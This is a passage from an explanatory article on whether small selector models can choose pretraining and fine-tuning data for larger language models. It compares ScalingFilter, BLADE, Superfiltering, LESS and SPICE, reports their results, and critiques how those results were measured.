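Small selectors may look better here than in the earlier experiment because the results were measured differently. Marion and colleagues compared selectors by the target's perplexity on ordinary web text. Ankner and colleagues found that the selected data raised the 1B target's perplexity on ordinary Pile text from 7.83 to 8.51, although the same model did better on the tasks.

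Some of the gain on the Pile probably came from changing the data mixture. Selection nearly doubled the shares of two web sources and cut those of PubMed Central, arXiv and GitHub to a third or less of their original values. The 3B target model's score on symbolic problems fell from 4.88 to 2.91. Comparing the results with training on a random sample with the same domain proportions would show how much the selection of individual documents added.

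On Dolma, the gain shrank by more than half when the target grew from 1B to 3B. The 125M model's choices may suit a larger target less well, or larger targets may need less filtering of any kind. The smaller gain could also be noise, as each experiment had only two runs. A 3B selector would help separate these explanations, but all the selectors had 125M parameters, so we don't know what share of the possible gain they achieved.

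### Using the difference between two sizes

Most of these methods treat differences between small and large models as a nuisance. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *ScalingFilter*, use them as the score:

quality factor = perplexity of the smaller model / perplexity of the larger model.

Suppose the two models have perplexities of 60 and 30 on a legal judgment, and 12 and 10 on a repetitive product list. The judgment scores 2.0 and the list 1.2, so the filter ranks the judgment higher, even though both models find it harder to predict. This suits a large target model, because the score is higher for text that a larger model predicts much better than a small one.

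ScalingFilter used two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 774 million parameters, to score training documents for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Each filter kept 70% of the documents. Averaged over seven tests, the larger model scored 51.27% with ScalingFilter, 50.15% with filtering by the 774M model's perplexity alone, and 48.18% with random selection.

The theoretical argument for the score is weaker. Li, Wei and colleagues start from an earlier finding that, on better datasets, developers should put more of any extra compute into model size. That finding compares models trained on different datasets, whereas ScalingFilter compares two models trained on the same data by testing them on single documents. The larger model may predict a document better for reasons other than the document's quality, such as having memorised more text like it.

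The scoring models' training data also had a large effect. When both models had been trained on unfiltered web pages, the target's average fell to 50.30%, barely higher than with selection by perplexity alone. None of the selectors was the same size as the 1.3B target, so the results are good evidence that the method finds useful text, but they don't show how well a 1.3B selector would have worked.

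### A 7B model learning from a 1.1B model's choices

*BLADE* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both a small selector and one the size of the target model, and the small one did much worse. The method chooses individual tokens during training. At regular intervals, it copies the model and briefly trains the copy on both the selected tokens and some validation text. It then keeps the tokens whose predictions improve most from the original to the copy, since the validation text has probably made those easier to learn. The model still reads the other tokens as context but doesn't learn to predict them.

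The researchers trained Llama 2 7B further on mathematics, keeping 3 billion of 5 billion tokens. One run used tokens selected with Llama 2 7B itself, and another reused the tokens BLADE had selected with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

| Who chose the tokens | Average of nine tests | Average without the SAT test |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 32.3 | 33.2 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 37.2 | 36.8 |
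| Llama 2 7B itself | 43.8 | 46.5 |

Averaged over the nine tests, TinyLlama kept 43% of the gain, but the SAT test distorts this figure. Without it, the share falls to 27%. The SAT test probably has only 32 questions, since most of its scores are multiples of 1/32, and the 7B model did much worse on it with its own tokens (21.9) than with TinyLlama's (40.6).

Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model filters out hard but learnable text as noise. This is plausible, but BLADE also adapts its choices to the state of one particular model during training, so tokens chosen with a different 7B model might also have worked less well. Testing this would show how much of the drop in performance comes from model size and how much from using another model's choices.

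### Fine-tuning data

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on example requests and answers to teach it to follow instructions. These datasets are much smaller, so developers can score every example more carefully.

Three methods from 2024 made small selectors popular for this purpose. LESS compares the gradient of each training example with the gradients of a few examples from the target task. S2L groups examples by how a small model's loss on them changes during training, then samples from every group. Superfiltering uses GPT-2 to compute a score called instruction-following difficulty, which is

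difficulty = loss on the answer given the request / loss on the answer alone.

The score is the model's loss on an answer given the request, divided by its loss on the answer alone. If these losses are 1.8 and 2.0, the score is 0.9, so the request helps but the example is still hard. A score of 0.2 would mean that the request makes the answer much easier to predict. A score above 1 means that the request makes the answer harder to predict, which suggests that the two don't match. The method keeps the examples with the highest scores below 1.

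*SPICE* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of model size directly, using three selector models for each of five target models. Its method selects 10% of a pool of more than 90,000 examples. It favours examples whose gradients add information to those already chosen, and penalises gradients that point against the average. The table gives the average score on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

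| Target | Chosen by Qwen2 0.5B | Chosen by Qwen2 7B | Chosen by LLaMA 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 77.9 | 78.0 | 77.4 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 23.6 | 23.4 | 24.1 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51.4 | 51.4 | 50.9 |

Qwen2 7B averaged 67.0 across three tests when a model 14 times smaller selected its training data, and 67.2 when it selected the data itself. Solving one more of the 164 problems in HumanEval, one of the three tests, would account for that difference.

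Chang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that selectors work less well when the target model comes from a different family. The first four rows fit that conclusion, but the last doesn't, since LLaMA 2 70B did slightly better with either Qwen2 selector than with the smaller LLaMA. Several of the differences are small enough that they could be noise. The two largest targets had no selector of their own size, because scoring the data with one would have taken too much compute.

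These results look much better for small selectors than BLADE's do, but the choice of data also made less difference here. On every target, the three selections gave scores within 1.2 points of each other, whereas in BLADE the data the 7B model selected for itself beat random selection by 11.5 points. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples mostly draws on what a model already knows, which may be why the exact choice of examples mattered less.

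The selection rule can greatly change which examples are chosen. LESS chose only 1% to 2% of the examples that SPICE chose, below the roughly 10% expected by chance. SPICE tended to choose short instructions, while LESS chose the longest. A 0.5B model can probably detect such simple features as well as a 7B model can, which may be another reason selector size mattered so little.

A team without the compute to run a selector as large as its target model could still measure how much of the gain a smaller selector keeps on a smaller target. For example, it could choose data for a 1B model with selectors of 125M, 350M and 1B parameters, then train the 1B model on each selection and on a random sample. If the 125M selector keeps only a third of the 1B selector's gain over random data, there is little reason to trust it to choose data for a 70B model.
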